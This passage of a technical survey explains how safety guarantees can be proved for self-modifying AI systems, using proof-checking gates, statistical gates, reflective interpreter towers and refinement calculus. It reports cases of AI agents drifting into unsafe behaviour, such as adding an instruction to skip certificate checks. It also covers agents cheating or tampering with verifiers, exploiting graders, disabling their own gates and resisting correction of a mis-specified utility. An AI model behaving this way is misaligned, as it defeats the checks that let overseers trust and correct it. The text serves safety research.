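# Alignment guarantees stated over an abstract interface of self-modification

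## What a self-modification interface is and what a guarantee over it says

A computer system modifies itself when it changes the program that determines what it does. This practice is old and mostly routine. *Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) applies the term self-modifying code to any program that loads, generates or alters code while it runs, including operating-system boot loaders and just-in-time compilers, which produce machine instructions during execution. AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, modify themselves in a looser sense. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), such an agent may use its own experience to update its underlying model's parameters (weights), its stored memories, its tools and skills, or the rules that organise its work.

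These changes can persist after the tasks that prompted them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects, so the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A designer who wants to rule out this kind of drift needs an argument that covers future versions of the system.

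### Why a proof about one program expires

Formal verification gives software engineers their strongest evidence about a program, a computer-checked mathematical proof that it meets a written requirement. Each proof is about a specific piece of code. For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, and their theorem is about the exact bytes of one compiled kernel file and one initial disk image. If someone changes an instruction in the kernel, the theorem still holds for the original but doesn't cover the modified version. The usual methods also assume that code in memory never changes, so they don't apply to self-modifying code. Shao and colleagues removed that assumption by treating code as ordinary data within the proof. Buzzetti (2026), in *Smocq*, has since extended a proof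 tool to real code that rewrites parts of its own instructions, but reports that there are still few ways to prove such programs safe.

One remedy is to prove everything again after each change, but this can take a lot of work. seL4, another verified operating-system kernel, has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added a single feature, updating the proofs took around a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites a review that found seL4's verification "creates a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel."

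AI has considerably reduced the work of proving software correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents extensively to write 1.6 million lines of proof for xv6's 6,657 lines of code, and the project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. Repeated proof may well become practical, but each proof would still certify only one version, and the next version would need its own. This limitation is greatest when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, since, as Pu and colleagues note, guarantees for the old mechanism then need checking again.

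*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as an operator that takes the index number of a program and returns the index number of its replacement. Even if the current program is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine in general whether its replacement will be. The argument rests on Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. That seems too pessimistic about self-modification as a whole. The paper grants that containment methods can provide a guarantee by giving something up, and one thing they can give up is the generality of the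 operator. A designer who restricts the permitted changes in advance may be able to prove that all of them are harmless without deciding the question for arbitrary programs.

### The interface of a purchasing agent

A self-modification interface is an abstract description of such a restriction. It specifies the states represented in a proof, the modifications the system may make, and the conditions each modification must meet. The implementation is the program, weights and hardware of an actual system. Many implementations can fit the same interface.

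Suppose an agent buys office supplies under a spending cap of 100. A variable s, initially 0, holds the amount spent so far. A planner, which might be a language model with a prompt, proposes a purchase of cost c. A separate payment routine checks whether s + c ≤ 100. If so, it pays and adds c to s. Otherwise, it pays nothing and leaves s unchanged. Between purchases, the agent may replace its planner with any other program that proposes a cost, but it may not replace the payment routine.

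Each replacement of the planner is a modification step, and the resulting agent is the successor. A trace is the record of one run as seen through the interface. In one possible trace, the agent has spent 70 when it installs a new planner. The new planner proposes a purchase of 25, so t = 95 and s becomes 95. The agent then installs another planner, which proposes a purchase of 10. This makes t = 105, so the routine makes no payment and s stays at 95. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, whether the step is a purchase or a modification. The natural candidate for this agent is s ≤ 100.

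The interface shows s, c, t, the cap, the payment routine's test, and the fact that the planner can change. It hides the planner's code, size, skill, aim, and choice of goods. It also hides how the machine stores numbers and whether other software can reach the bank account. Most of this is deliberate. Because the proof doesn't refer to the planner's code, the result also applies to planners that nobody has written yet. However, the truth of the guarantee depends on some of the hidden facts, and each of these is called a leak.

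Abstraction becomes necessary when successors are more capable than their designers. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. Work on tiling agents, which studies how an agent could trust a successor's reasoning, grows out of the same problem.

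An interface also has to specify what may change, and "the agent modifies itself" is too vague to do that. *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes changes to a low-level rule, to a control rule, and to the norm by which a system evaluates its own revisions. Pu and colleagues make a similar distinction using the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might rewrite its prompt so that it runs tests first. It might instead rewrite the rule that selects its training examples, to include more corrected failures. Or it might rewrite the procedure that revises such rules, so that it searches over several candidate rules instead of making one simple adjustment. A proof over an interface that permits only prompt changes does not apply to an agent that makes either of the other two changes.

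The payment routine stays outside the replaceable part so that self-modification cannot rewrite it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers programs that can rewrite every region of their own source, and derives the corollary that some possible course of self-modification rewrites any safety rule inside that source. A built-in evaluator that vetoes such rewrites does not help in the end, since the evaluator is source code too. Unconditional protection therefore requires a boundary that the program cannot write to, whether in a separate runtime, in hardware or in an institution. For the purchasing agent, this means that no planner may have write access to the routine, to s or to the number 100. Other designs let more of the system change, but a checker admits each change only if there is evidence for it. One example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite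 any part of its code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial.

### The guarantee in full

Write I for the interface and V for the property that the designers want to preserve. The guarantee reads:

If an implementation M conforms to the interface I, the property V holds for M and for every successor along any sequence of modifications that I permits.

Conformance is the claim that an implementation behaves as the interface specifies. For the purchasing agent, the guarantee is that s never exceeds 100 in any system whose payment routine works as described, however often the agent replaces its planner. The new planners need not be competent or well-meaning. The guarantee covers only permitted modifications, so it no longer applies if the agent finds a way to overwrite the payment routine, which the interface does not allow.

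Traces make the structure easier to see. Let Tr(I) be the set of all traces that the interface allows, and Tr(M) the set of traces that M can produce. The guarantee then follows from two separate claims:

- Theorem: every trace in Tr(I) satisfies V.
- Conformance: Tr(M) ⊆ Tr(I), so M produces no trace that the interface rules out.

Mathematicians can prove the theorem once, without looking at any particular system. Conformance needs an argument for each implementation, and the argument has to cover the whole run. It is not enough that the agent fits the interface on its first day, if some permitted planner could later tamper with s. (The inference from the two claims also assumes that one can judge V on each trace separately. That is so for a spending cap, but not for every property that matters in alignment.)

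Engineers who verify software-controlled machines, such as cars and aircraft, use the same division. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) proves safety for a model of the machine, and the result transfers if the real machine reaches only states that the model can reach. If it reaches any other state, the proof no longer guarantees safety. The paper's running example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least once in every interval of length ε, a controller picks a flow rate between an outflow of 1 and an inflow of (m − x)/ε. The model leaves open how the controller chooses within that range, so the proof that the tank never overflows holds for every controller that respects the range. In the purchasing example, the planner's freedom to propose any cost corresponds to the controller's freedom to choose a rate, and the payment routine's test corresponds to the limit on the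 flow.

Conformance is usually the weaker half. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's developers assume is correct, including about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich include boot code and assembly in their proof, which relies instead on a formal model of the processor. RISC-V International, the body behind the processor standard, has adopted that model, but the project found a bug in it.

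When nobody can prove that a running system conforms to its model, monitors can still watch for deviations. ModelPlex generates monitors that compare successive states of the running system with the model and hand control to a fail-safe procedure when the two diverge. To guarantee safety and not just detection, the method has to assume a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies a related idea to software that improves itself. It uses an exhaustive machine check of a bounded model to verify that no action bypasses the safety controls, and compares traces to connect the model to the running system. The core property held through six further releases, one of which added a capability without needing a new invariant. This is encouraging for the idea that a guarantee can survive change, although the check covers cases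 only up to the model's bound.

An older philosophical objection is that such guarantees confuse algorithms with running programs. The essay *Program verification* argues that algorithms are logical structures and can be reasoned about by proof, but a running program is a causal process, and a completely reliable guarantee of its performance "is not even a theoretical possibility." Separating the theorem from conformance largely concedes the point. The theorem is about the interface, which is a logical object, while conformance ultimately depends on assumptions about physical machines, a kind of assumption that seL4's developers themselves say needs validation by other means.

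### Three readings of value preservation

So far V has been a spending limit, which is a minimal kind of value. When people say that a self-modifying system keeps its values, they may mean any of three properties, and researchers have proved results about each.

Bounded behaviour is the property in the purchasing example. Whatever the successor is like inside, its conduct stays within a stated limit.

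Sameness of utility concerns how the successor evaluates outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of events, with higher numbers for better histories. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action combines an act in the world with a choice of the utility function uₜ₊₁ it will use next. The utility function stays the same if uₜ₊₁ = u₁ at every step t. In a companion model, the agent chooses its next policy (its rule for selecting actions), and its utility function never changes.

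Absence of a preference for change concerns the agent's choices. An agent may be able to rewrite its utility function but rank every rewrite below leaving it alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proposition that, under the paper's definitions, the agent will not choose to modify its utility function.

Proving one of these properties does not prove the others. If the purchasing agent replaces a planner that looks for useful supplies with one that scores purchases by how much money they use up, the successor has an entirely different utility function, but the cap still holds. An agent can also keep its utility function and behave worse. Everitt and colleagues' policy model allows this, since a bad new policy can accompany an unchanged u₁. If u₁ rewards only the number of useful items delivered, a successor with the same u₁ and a second payment card has no reason to stop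 at 100.

An agent's preferences about self-modification also don't determine whether it happens. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. If an engineer fixes the bug, the agent's utility function stays as it was, but an agent that favoured the command before would still favour submitting it through any other opening. An agent with no wish to change may also change by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its own computer, which counts as self-modification because it alters how the rover will act from then on.

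None of the three shows that the values were good to begin with. seL4's developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean." An agent that prefers to keep its utility function will keep it even if it is badly specified, and Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist designers who try to correct the mistake.

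## Checking every modification before it takes effect

The purchasing agent stays under its cap because no planner can change the payment routine. Suppose its designers now want the agent to be able to replace that routine too, perhaps with a faster one. They can no longer protect the cap by making the routine off limits, but they can add a checker that examines each proposed change before it takes effect. The checker admits a change only if it comes with evidence that it is harmless, so nobody has to trust the proposer, which is whatever suggests the changes.

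### Induction over modification steps

The proof that such a system keeps its invariant is short. Write xₙ for the state of the whole system after n steps, including the code it is running, and Inv for the invariant. The proof needs three facts:

1. Inv holds in the initial state x₀.
2. If Inv holds before an ordinary step, such as a purchase, it holds afterwards.
3. If Inv holds and the gate admits a modification, Inv still holds once the modification is in place.

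When the gate refuses a modification, the state does not change. Inv therefore carries over from x₀ to x₁, from x₁ to x₂, and so on. If Inv implies the property V that the designers care about, V also holds in every state. The argument does not depend on who or what proposes the modifications, which could be an engineer, a language model or an attacker.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing Inv. The invariant s ≤ 100 was enough for the original agent, but it is too weak once the payment routine can change. An agent that has spent 70 could install a routine that doesn't test the limit. Installing it preserves s ≤ 100 because s stays at 70, but a later purchase of 40 takes s to 110. The invariant must therefore also state that the current routine never makes a payment that would take s above 100, and the gate must require a proof of this condition for every new routine.

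The same reasoning applies to the gate. A modification that switched it off would leave s and the payment routine unchanged, but the next modification would not be checked. Designers can put the gate where modifications cannot reach it, or require evidence about replacement gates too.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind keeps its gate inside the code that it can rewrite. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*, starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the machine's own initial program and a utility function u, typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. Only a few fixed instructions can extend a proof, for instance by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no invalid step can enter. The machine carries out a rewrite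 once it has proved a theorem of this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

The rewrite can replace all of the software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, each such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because the right-hand side already accounts for everything the current program would do if it kept running, including any better rewrite it would find later.

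Each of the Gödel machine's proofs has to compare two whole futures, including whatever the new program will later do to itself. The induction requires much less, because an invariant gate only has to establish that a condition survives one step.

Finding such a proof could take a very long time. The initial search gives each proof-writing program a share of running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, the search may take about 10³⁰ times as long to finish running a 30-instruction program as the program would take on its own. Schmidhuber says the search has the optimal order of complexity because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. He suggests that the machine could later rewrite the searcher to be faster, but it would have to find the first such rewrite with the slow search.

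AI systems can now find many proofs far more efficiently, which removes part of the problem. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that someone also has to supply a model of the system from which the proof could follow. This is hard for complex learning systems. For example, nobody has axioms that imply that a lower learning rate will make a neural network more accurate on new photographs.

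A gate that accepts only proved improvements will also refuse good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. They then construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate refuses it. The candidate is an improvement on a program that scores 0 exactly when the gate refuses it. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all improvements and nothing else. Rice's theorem already implies this, but the construction also produces a program that the gate misjudges. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts a bad change but must miss infinitely many good ones.

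Missing an improvement is tolerable for value preservation, because the system ends up less capable than it could have been but Inv stays true. A gate that refuses every modification also keeps Inv true, so designers can start there and ask how much useful change they can let through. Schmidhuber plays down the loss, arguing that humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. But in ordinary engineering, people adopt changes without proof because they did well in tests.

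### Amin's tower of interpreters

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies proof-checking to programming languages that can change their own meaning. In a reflective language, a program can inspect and alter its interpreter, which is the program that runs it. Black, a reflective language from the 1990s, has a tower of interpreters. The user's program is level 0, level 1 interprets it, level 2 interprets level 1, and the system creates further levels on demand.

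Researchers mostly retreated from such languages because they couldn't reason about programs whose meaning might change while they ran. A theorem by Mitchell Wand, discussed in a later section, made this difficulty precise in one setting. Amin argues that the field lacked a practical way to check modifications. Proof checkers now work at scale, and language models can write both a modification and its proof.

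The design has three components. The substrate is the system that changes, the gate is a small trusted checker, and the proposer supplies a modification and the evidence the gate requires. Systems of this type vary in six properties, which the table lists for Amin's tower and for a purchasing agent that can replace its payment routine.

| Property | Meaning | Amin's tower | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
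| Substrate kind | What changes | A tower of interpreters | The agent's code |
| Modification kind | The change that the gate judges | Overwriting the rule for applying functions | Installing a new payment routine |
| Evidence kind | What the gate examines | A proof in Lean, a proof-checking language | A proof about the new routine |
| Policy | The condition on each change | Whatever worked before gives the same result | The routine never pays beyond the cap |
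| Guarantee | What follows for any sequence of changes | The tower still does everything the original did | s never exceeds 100 |
| Reflective depth | Whether the gate can change | Yes, through the gate one level up | No |

The guarantee for all the changes together follows by induction from the policy on each one. In the tower, each change must be a conservative extension, meaning it may give results to programs that had none but may not alter existing results. If one version of the tower conservatively extends the original, then any conservative extension of that version also conservatively extends the original.

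Amin's example changes how the interpreter applies functions. In Black's notation, (+ 1 2) applies the operator + to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) normally has no result, because 2 is not a function. The rule for applying functions, base-apply, is stored in an ordinary memory cell one level up. A program at level 0 proposes to overwrite it with a new rule, multn. If the operator is a number, multn multiplies it by the other numbers. Otherwise, multn passes the expression to the old rule. The proposal includes a Lean proof that multn is a conservative extension. The gate between levels 0 and 1 checks the proof and admits the change, after which (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

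Another proposed rule would double every numeric result. Under that rule, (+ 1 2) would give 6, so the rule is not a conservative extension and no valid proof exists. The gate rejects it before it enters the running system.

Conservative extension is a useful policy for a programming language, but it is weaker than it may look as a safety property. It preserves existing results but allows any behavior in cases that used to fail. If an agent is safe partly because some command produces an error, such as a transfer to an unknown bank account, a conservative extension could make that command work.

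### Letting the policies change

Amin (username namin) has published a machine-checked theorem about reflective towers in *lean-grey*, a model inspired by Black. Each level of the tower has a rule for how the level below applies functions and a policy for which changes to that rule to admit. The command (em body) runs body one level up. The command (install n) tries to install the nth modification on a list, and (installPolicy n) replaces the level's policy with the nth policy in a table.

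The theorem, eval_tower_conservative, has this form once we leave out some parameters:

SafeEvolution(P, T) and eval(exp, T) = (v, T′) imply TowerConservative(T, T′) and SafeEvolution(P, T′)

Here T is the tower before the program exp runs, T′ is the tower afterwards, v is the program's result and P is the table of policies. If SafeEvolution holds at the start and the program finishes, the new tower conservatively extends the old one and SafeEvolution still holds. The program may change rules and policies at any level. Because SafeEvolution holds for the new tower too, the theorem applies again to the next program, which is the induction step.

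SafeEvolution requires every policy in the tower and in the table to be universally sound. A policy is universally sound if, for every rule r and every modification m that the policy admits on top of r, the modified rule m(r) conservatively extends r.

Universal soundness requires a policy to be sound for every rule, because a policy that is sound for one rule can be unsound for the rule that replaces it. Consider a policy that admits any change affecting only expressions that start with a number. This policy is sound for the original rule, under which those expressions have no result. Suppose it admits multn, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The policy is then no longer sound, because it would also admit a rule that adds the numbers, which would change the result of (2 3 4) from 24 to 9.

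Policies can change without breaking the theorem for a similar reason. A program can choose replacements only from the table, and SafeEvolution covers every entry, so any replacement is universally sound too. The system can therefore revise its own standards, but only within a set that someone has verified in advance.

A counterexample in *lean-grey* shows why the theorem needs SafeEvolution. Under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a modification named badMod, which makes primitive operations return 0. Existing programs then give different results, so the new tower is not a conservative extension. One of the project's own demonstrations also falls outside the theorem. In it, a program replaces a policy that rejects everything with the one that accepts everything, then installs multn. The change happens to be harmless, but the new policy does not guarantee that.

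The people who set up the tower have to establish SafeEvolution from outside. Amin suspects, but has not proved, that no program in the tower could verify SafeEvolution for itself. This question is related to Löb's theorem, which a later section covers. The model also limits each modification to a new behaviour and a test for when it applies, whereas Black allows arbitrary code.

A second project, namin's *lean-green*, is closer to a working interpreter, and its results are correspondingly weaker. Its main theorem covers only the first replacement of the built-in rule. The gate can handle later replacements, but Amin has not yet extended the theorem to them. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than full conservative extension, because it lets functions differ in the stored variables they carry. No theorem covers the whole program that runs the proposals.

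That last gap matters because the project uses a language model, Claude, as its proposer. Lean has to process the model's text before the gate checks the result, and malicious commands in the text can take effect during that processing. *lean-green* describes this part as demonstration scaffolding, not a security boundary. The gate fixes the current policy before it evaluates the proposed code. Otherwise, a proposal could install a looser policy during its own evaluation and then pass under it. The induction treats checking and installing as a single step, so an implementation has to ensure that they happen as one.

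### Where the gate has to be

A program with write access to its own gate might delete it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make this worry precise by showing that any safety rule in a program's source can be rewritten through some course of self-modification. Their proof concerns programs that contain a full description of themselves and repeatedly output their own successors. To reach any chosen code, the program runs through possible strings of stored data until it holds that code, then outputs it. It can even replace the part that does the rewriting, by storing a new version as data, redirecting execution to that version and overwriting the old one.

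Throughout the main construction, however, the program's evaluator accepts every change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a stricter evaluator limits only which changes a system actually makes, not which are possible in principle. A safety guarantee, though, only needs to cover the changes a system actually makes. If an internal gate admits only changes that preserve Inv, and Inv includes the soundness of the gate, the induction shows that no run under that gate reaches the bad code. The corollary does not contradict this, because it is about runs under a different gate.

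The corollary does show that an internal gate is fragile. If the gate wrongly admits one change, that change can remove the gate, and then nothing checks later changes. If the gate is outside the program's write access, a mistake may still do damage, but the gate still checks the next proposal. This is a good reason to keep the gate outside, as Zhang and colleagues recommend and several recent self-improving systems do.

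An external gate can still be wrong. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness, the code and tools around its language model. A protected kernel grades the agent's work in a separate sandbox and ignores the agent's account of what it ran. If a self-modification produces a suspiciously large gain, the system sets the modification aside for review. Even so, two of the grading programs the human operator wrote were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed.

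### Gates that accept other evidence

Few self-improving systems can supply a proof about each modification. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean and can rewrite its prompts, tools and working methods. A rewritten agent only has to pass basic tests to confirm that it runs. The strict check comes later, when a fixed runtime verifies each proof the agent produces.

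The agent could cheat in many ways, and the runtime blocks each one separately. It checks the proof against the original problem statement, so the agent cannot substitute an easier theorem. It rejects the placeholders that Lean accepts in unfinished proofs. It also runs the agent's code in separate processes and reverts or rejects any tampering with the verifier's files. Over 15 generations, the agent went from solving 12.7% of 244 held-out problems to solving 45.1%. In this run, the training problems got harder as the agent improved. With a fixed set of training problems, the best agent solved 32.0%.

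The guarantee here is that every solution counted is a valid proof. It does not ensure that the rewritten agent kept any other property, and held-out performance did not rise at every step. Checking outputs is enough when only the outputs matter and a checker can judge each one before anyone relies on it, and theorem proving meets these conditions unusually well.

Wu and colleagues replace proof with statistics. Their gate compares a proposed version with the current one on fresh data and adopts it only if a statistical test supports an improvement. Any one test can be wrong, so the designers fix an error budget δ for the whole run and give the kth test a share αₖ. Then:

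P(the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

One suitable choice is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), which sums to δ over an infinite sequence. With δ = 0.05, the first test has an error rate of 0.025 and the tenth has about 0.00045. The bound holds even if the proposer learns from earlier tests, as long as each test remains valid given what came before. The proposer must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

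Wu and colleagues tested this on a system that adjusts the settings of a numerical integration method, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. When the system adopted changes after a quick screening on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one adoption that was not an improvement. With the certificates, no run did, but the system needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each change also produced no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the certificates, so the shared budget was not responsible for the difference. In a small test with a real image classifier, the gate accepted a lower learning rate that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It then rejected a second change that had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain on the confirmation data.

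Proofs have an advantage over statistical tests in long runs, because a valid proof is as good at step 1,000 as at step 1, while a statistical gate with a fixed error budget becomes stricter with each attempt. In one simulated setting with at most 512 samples, a real but modest improvement passed 28.7% of the time at an error rate of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the rate for the tenth attempt. The statistical certificate also concerns average performance on a chosen measure. Wu and colleagues note that it does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases, so it would be poor evidence that an agent never exceeds a spending cap.

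A modification can also change the tasks and data an agent encounters later. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a penalty for this shift to a similar gate, but leaves open whether the combined method is safe when the agent generates its own proposals. The gate can also be set to tolerate a small loss from each change, which is risky over a long sequence. If 100 changes each lose up to ε, the total loss can reach 100ε, so "at most slightly worse than the last version" does not work as an invariant. The system solved four more of 52 software tasks with one language model and five more with another, but these runs left out the certificate gate because it took too long, so they are not evidence for it.

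*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of erosion by requiring a positive lower bound on each gain. Its gate estimates how much a change helps on tasks the agent was failing and how much it alters performance on tasks the agent was completing. Suppose the agent fails 40% of tasks, and the gate allows performance on the other 60% to change by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, this lowers the overall score by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The gain on failed tasks must then raise the overall score by more than 0.03 plus a margin for estimation errors. With high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole sequence of changes, as long as the users' tasks and the reward stay the same. The gate cannot approve changes to an agent that is already close to a perfect score, because the remaining possible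 gain is too small to cover the margin.

These guarantees all concern a measured score, which can rise while what it is meant to measure gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which this happens at every step. For example, with ten tasks and a benchmark with a time limit, the first program solves all ten tasks but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and give up on another. After five updates, the program scores 5 on the benchmark but solves only five tasks. The gate's assessment of the benchmark score was correct at every step, and no deception was involved. An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

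Checking the safety condition directly removes the need for a score. The bounded-model check in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* does this for three conditions: no action takes effect without a matching permission token, each token works only once, and an agent does nothing after its supervisor halts it. The model has 291 reachable states, and the developers rerun the check at each release. To make sure the checker can detect violations, they also run it on deliberately broken models. It found a violation in each, after four, five and eight steps. Over the six later releases, the wider test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

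The same system can propose changes to its own policy rules. It applies a change automatically if the change makes the policy stricter, and requires human approval if the change makes it looser. A stricter policy only removes actions, so it cannot introduce a forbidden one. This works when V only forbids things. If V also requires something, such as paying a supplier on time, a long series of stricter policies could leave an agent that does nothing forbidden but fails to make the required payments.

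## Refinement: successors as implementations of one specification

One program refines another if it can take the other's place without breaking any of the other's guarantees. Refinement can protect both an agent's limits and the payments it is required to make. The designers of the purchasing agent can specify once what its payment routine must do, and treat every later routine as another implementation of that specification. Each proposer must then give the gate a proof of refinement.

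Edsger Dijkstra developed the underlying method in the mid-1970s, as the thesis chapter *Weakest Precondition Reasoning* recounts. Ralph-Johan Back then added specifications to Dijkstra's programming language. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) turned the combination into rules for deriving programs from specifications.

### Working backwards from an outcome

Dijkstra's method works backward from the result. For an outcome R, such as s ≤ 100, the weakest precondition wp(P, R) describes all the starting states from which the program P is certain to finish with R true. It is the weakest such condition because it leaves out none of those states.

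Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, give rules for calculating weakest preconditions in a small language. The payment routine needs three of them (⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and"):

- Assignment: wp(x := e, R) is R with e written in place of x.
- Sequence: wp(P; Q, R) = wp(P, wp(Q, R)).
- Conditional: wp(if B then P else Q, R) = (B ⇒ wp(P, R)) ∧ (not B ⇒ wp(Q, R)).

Let p be the amount that the routine pays out for the current purchase, and assume that a cost c is never negative. The agent's original routine is:

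Pay: if s + c ≤ 100 then (p := c; s := s + c) else p := 0

By the assignment rule, s := s + c achieves s ≤ 100 exactly when s + c ≤ 100 beforehand. Setting p to 0 doesn't affect s, so that branch achieves s ≤ 100 only if it was true already. The conditional rule puts the two branches together:

wp(Pay, s ≤ 100) = (s + c ≤ 100 ⇒ s + c ≤ 100) ∧ (s + c > 100 ⇒ s ≤ 100)

The first half is always true, and the second half fails only when s is already above 100. The weakest precondition is therefore s ≤ 100. This is the same condition as the outcome, so s ≤ 100 is an invariant. The precondition does not restrict c, so the planner may propose any cost.

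Suppose a proposer offers a routine that pays whenever s ≤ 100, without adding c first. The same calculation gives s + c ≤ 100 as its weakest precondition for s ≤ 100. The routine is therefore safe only if the planner never proposes a payment that would take s above 100, and nobody has checked the planner.

### The refinement order

A specification statement describes a program that nobody has written yet. Morgan and colleagues write it as w : [pre, post]. It stands for a program that, if it starts in a state satisfying pre, finishes in a state satisfying post and changes only the variables in w. In the postcondition, s₀ means the value of s at the start. The designers of the purchasing agent might write (with ∨ for "or"):

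Spec = s, p : [s ≤ 100, (p = c ∧ s = s₀ + c ∧ s ≤ 100) ∨ (p = 0 ∧ s = s₀)]

If the agent is within its cap, the routine must either pay c, record it and stay within the cap, or pay nothing and leave the record alone. Specification statements have weakest preconditions too, so the calculus can compare them directly with ordinary programs:

S ⊑ T means that wp(S, R) ⇒ wp(T, R) for every outcome R.

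T refines S if, from every starting state, T is certain to achieve any outcome that S is certain to achieve. Morgan and colleagues illustrate this with a program that may halve x if x is even and may divide x by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. Starting from 6, it can finish with 3 or 2. Starting from 7, neither case applies and the program guarantees nothing. A second program halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, dropping any remainder. It always turns 6 into 3, and it turns 7 into 2. The second program refines the first by settling a choice that the first left open and by behaving predictably where the first might have failed.

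Both results that Spec allows keep s within the cap, so wp(Spec, s ≤ 100) is s ≤ 100. Therefore, if T refines Spec, T preserves the invariant.

The guarantee extends along a chain of successors because implication is transitive. If T₁ refines Spec, T₂ refines T₁, and so on up to Tₙ, then for every outcome R:

wp(Spec, R) ⇒ wp(T₁, R) ⇒ wp(T₂, R) ⇒ … ⇒ wp(Tₙ, R)

Each refinement step preserves everything the previous program guaranteed, so losses can't build up along the chain. The thousandth successor still achieves everything in Spec, even if its proposer compared it only with the 999th.

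A second property, monotonicity, lets the agent replace one component without a new proof about the others. If F is a larger program with a gap in it, then:

S ⊑ T implies F(S) ⊑ F(T)

For one purchase, the larger program is Plan; Pay. By the sequence rule, wp(Plan; Pay, R) is wp(Plan, wp(Pay, R)). If Plan′ refines Plan, the definition of refinement applies directly, with wp(Pay, R) as the outcome, and so Plan′; Pay refines Plan; Pay. Morgan and colleagues prove the general result by going through each way of building programs in their language. The interface can describe the planner as c : [true, c ≥ 0], meaning "set c to any amount that isn't negative." Every planner that finishes, proposes such an amount and changes nothing else refines this statement. (The agent as a whole may run indefinitely, and a weakest precondition only covers programs that finish, so the calculus applies to each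 purchase and induction joins the purchases together.)

Not every programming language has this property. Cavalcanti and colleagues point to private attributes in object-oriented languages. An improved class may lack private attributes that the old class had, and code that uses them would then fail. Self-modifying systems have a similar problem if one component can read another's source code. Suppose an auditing program blocks all purchases when the text of the payment routine differs from a stored copy. Installing a refinement of Pay would then stop the agent from buying anything. An interface that relies on monotonicity must prevent its components from depending on the text of each other's code.

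### Replacing the record of spending

Suppose a successor keeps track of the remaining budget r instead of the amount spent:

Pay′: if c ≤ r then (p := c; r := r − c) else p := 0

The refinement order can't compare Pay with Pay′ directly, because they use different variables. Data refinement handles this by adding a condition linking the old variable to the new one, here r + s = 100. The planner and the sellers see only c and p, so the designers may swap s for r as long as the costs and payments still match.

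The proof runs the two routines side by side from linked states and checks that they stay linked. There are two cases:

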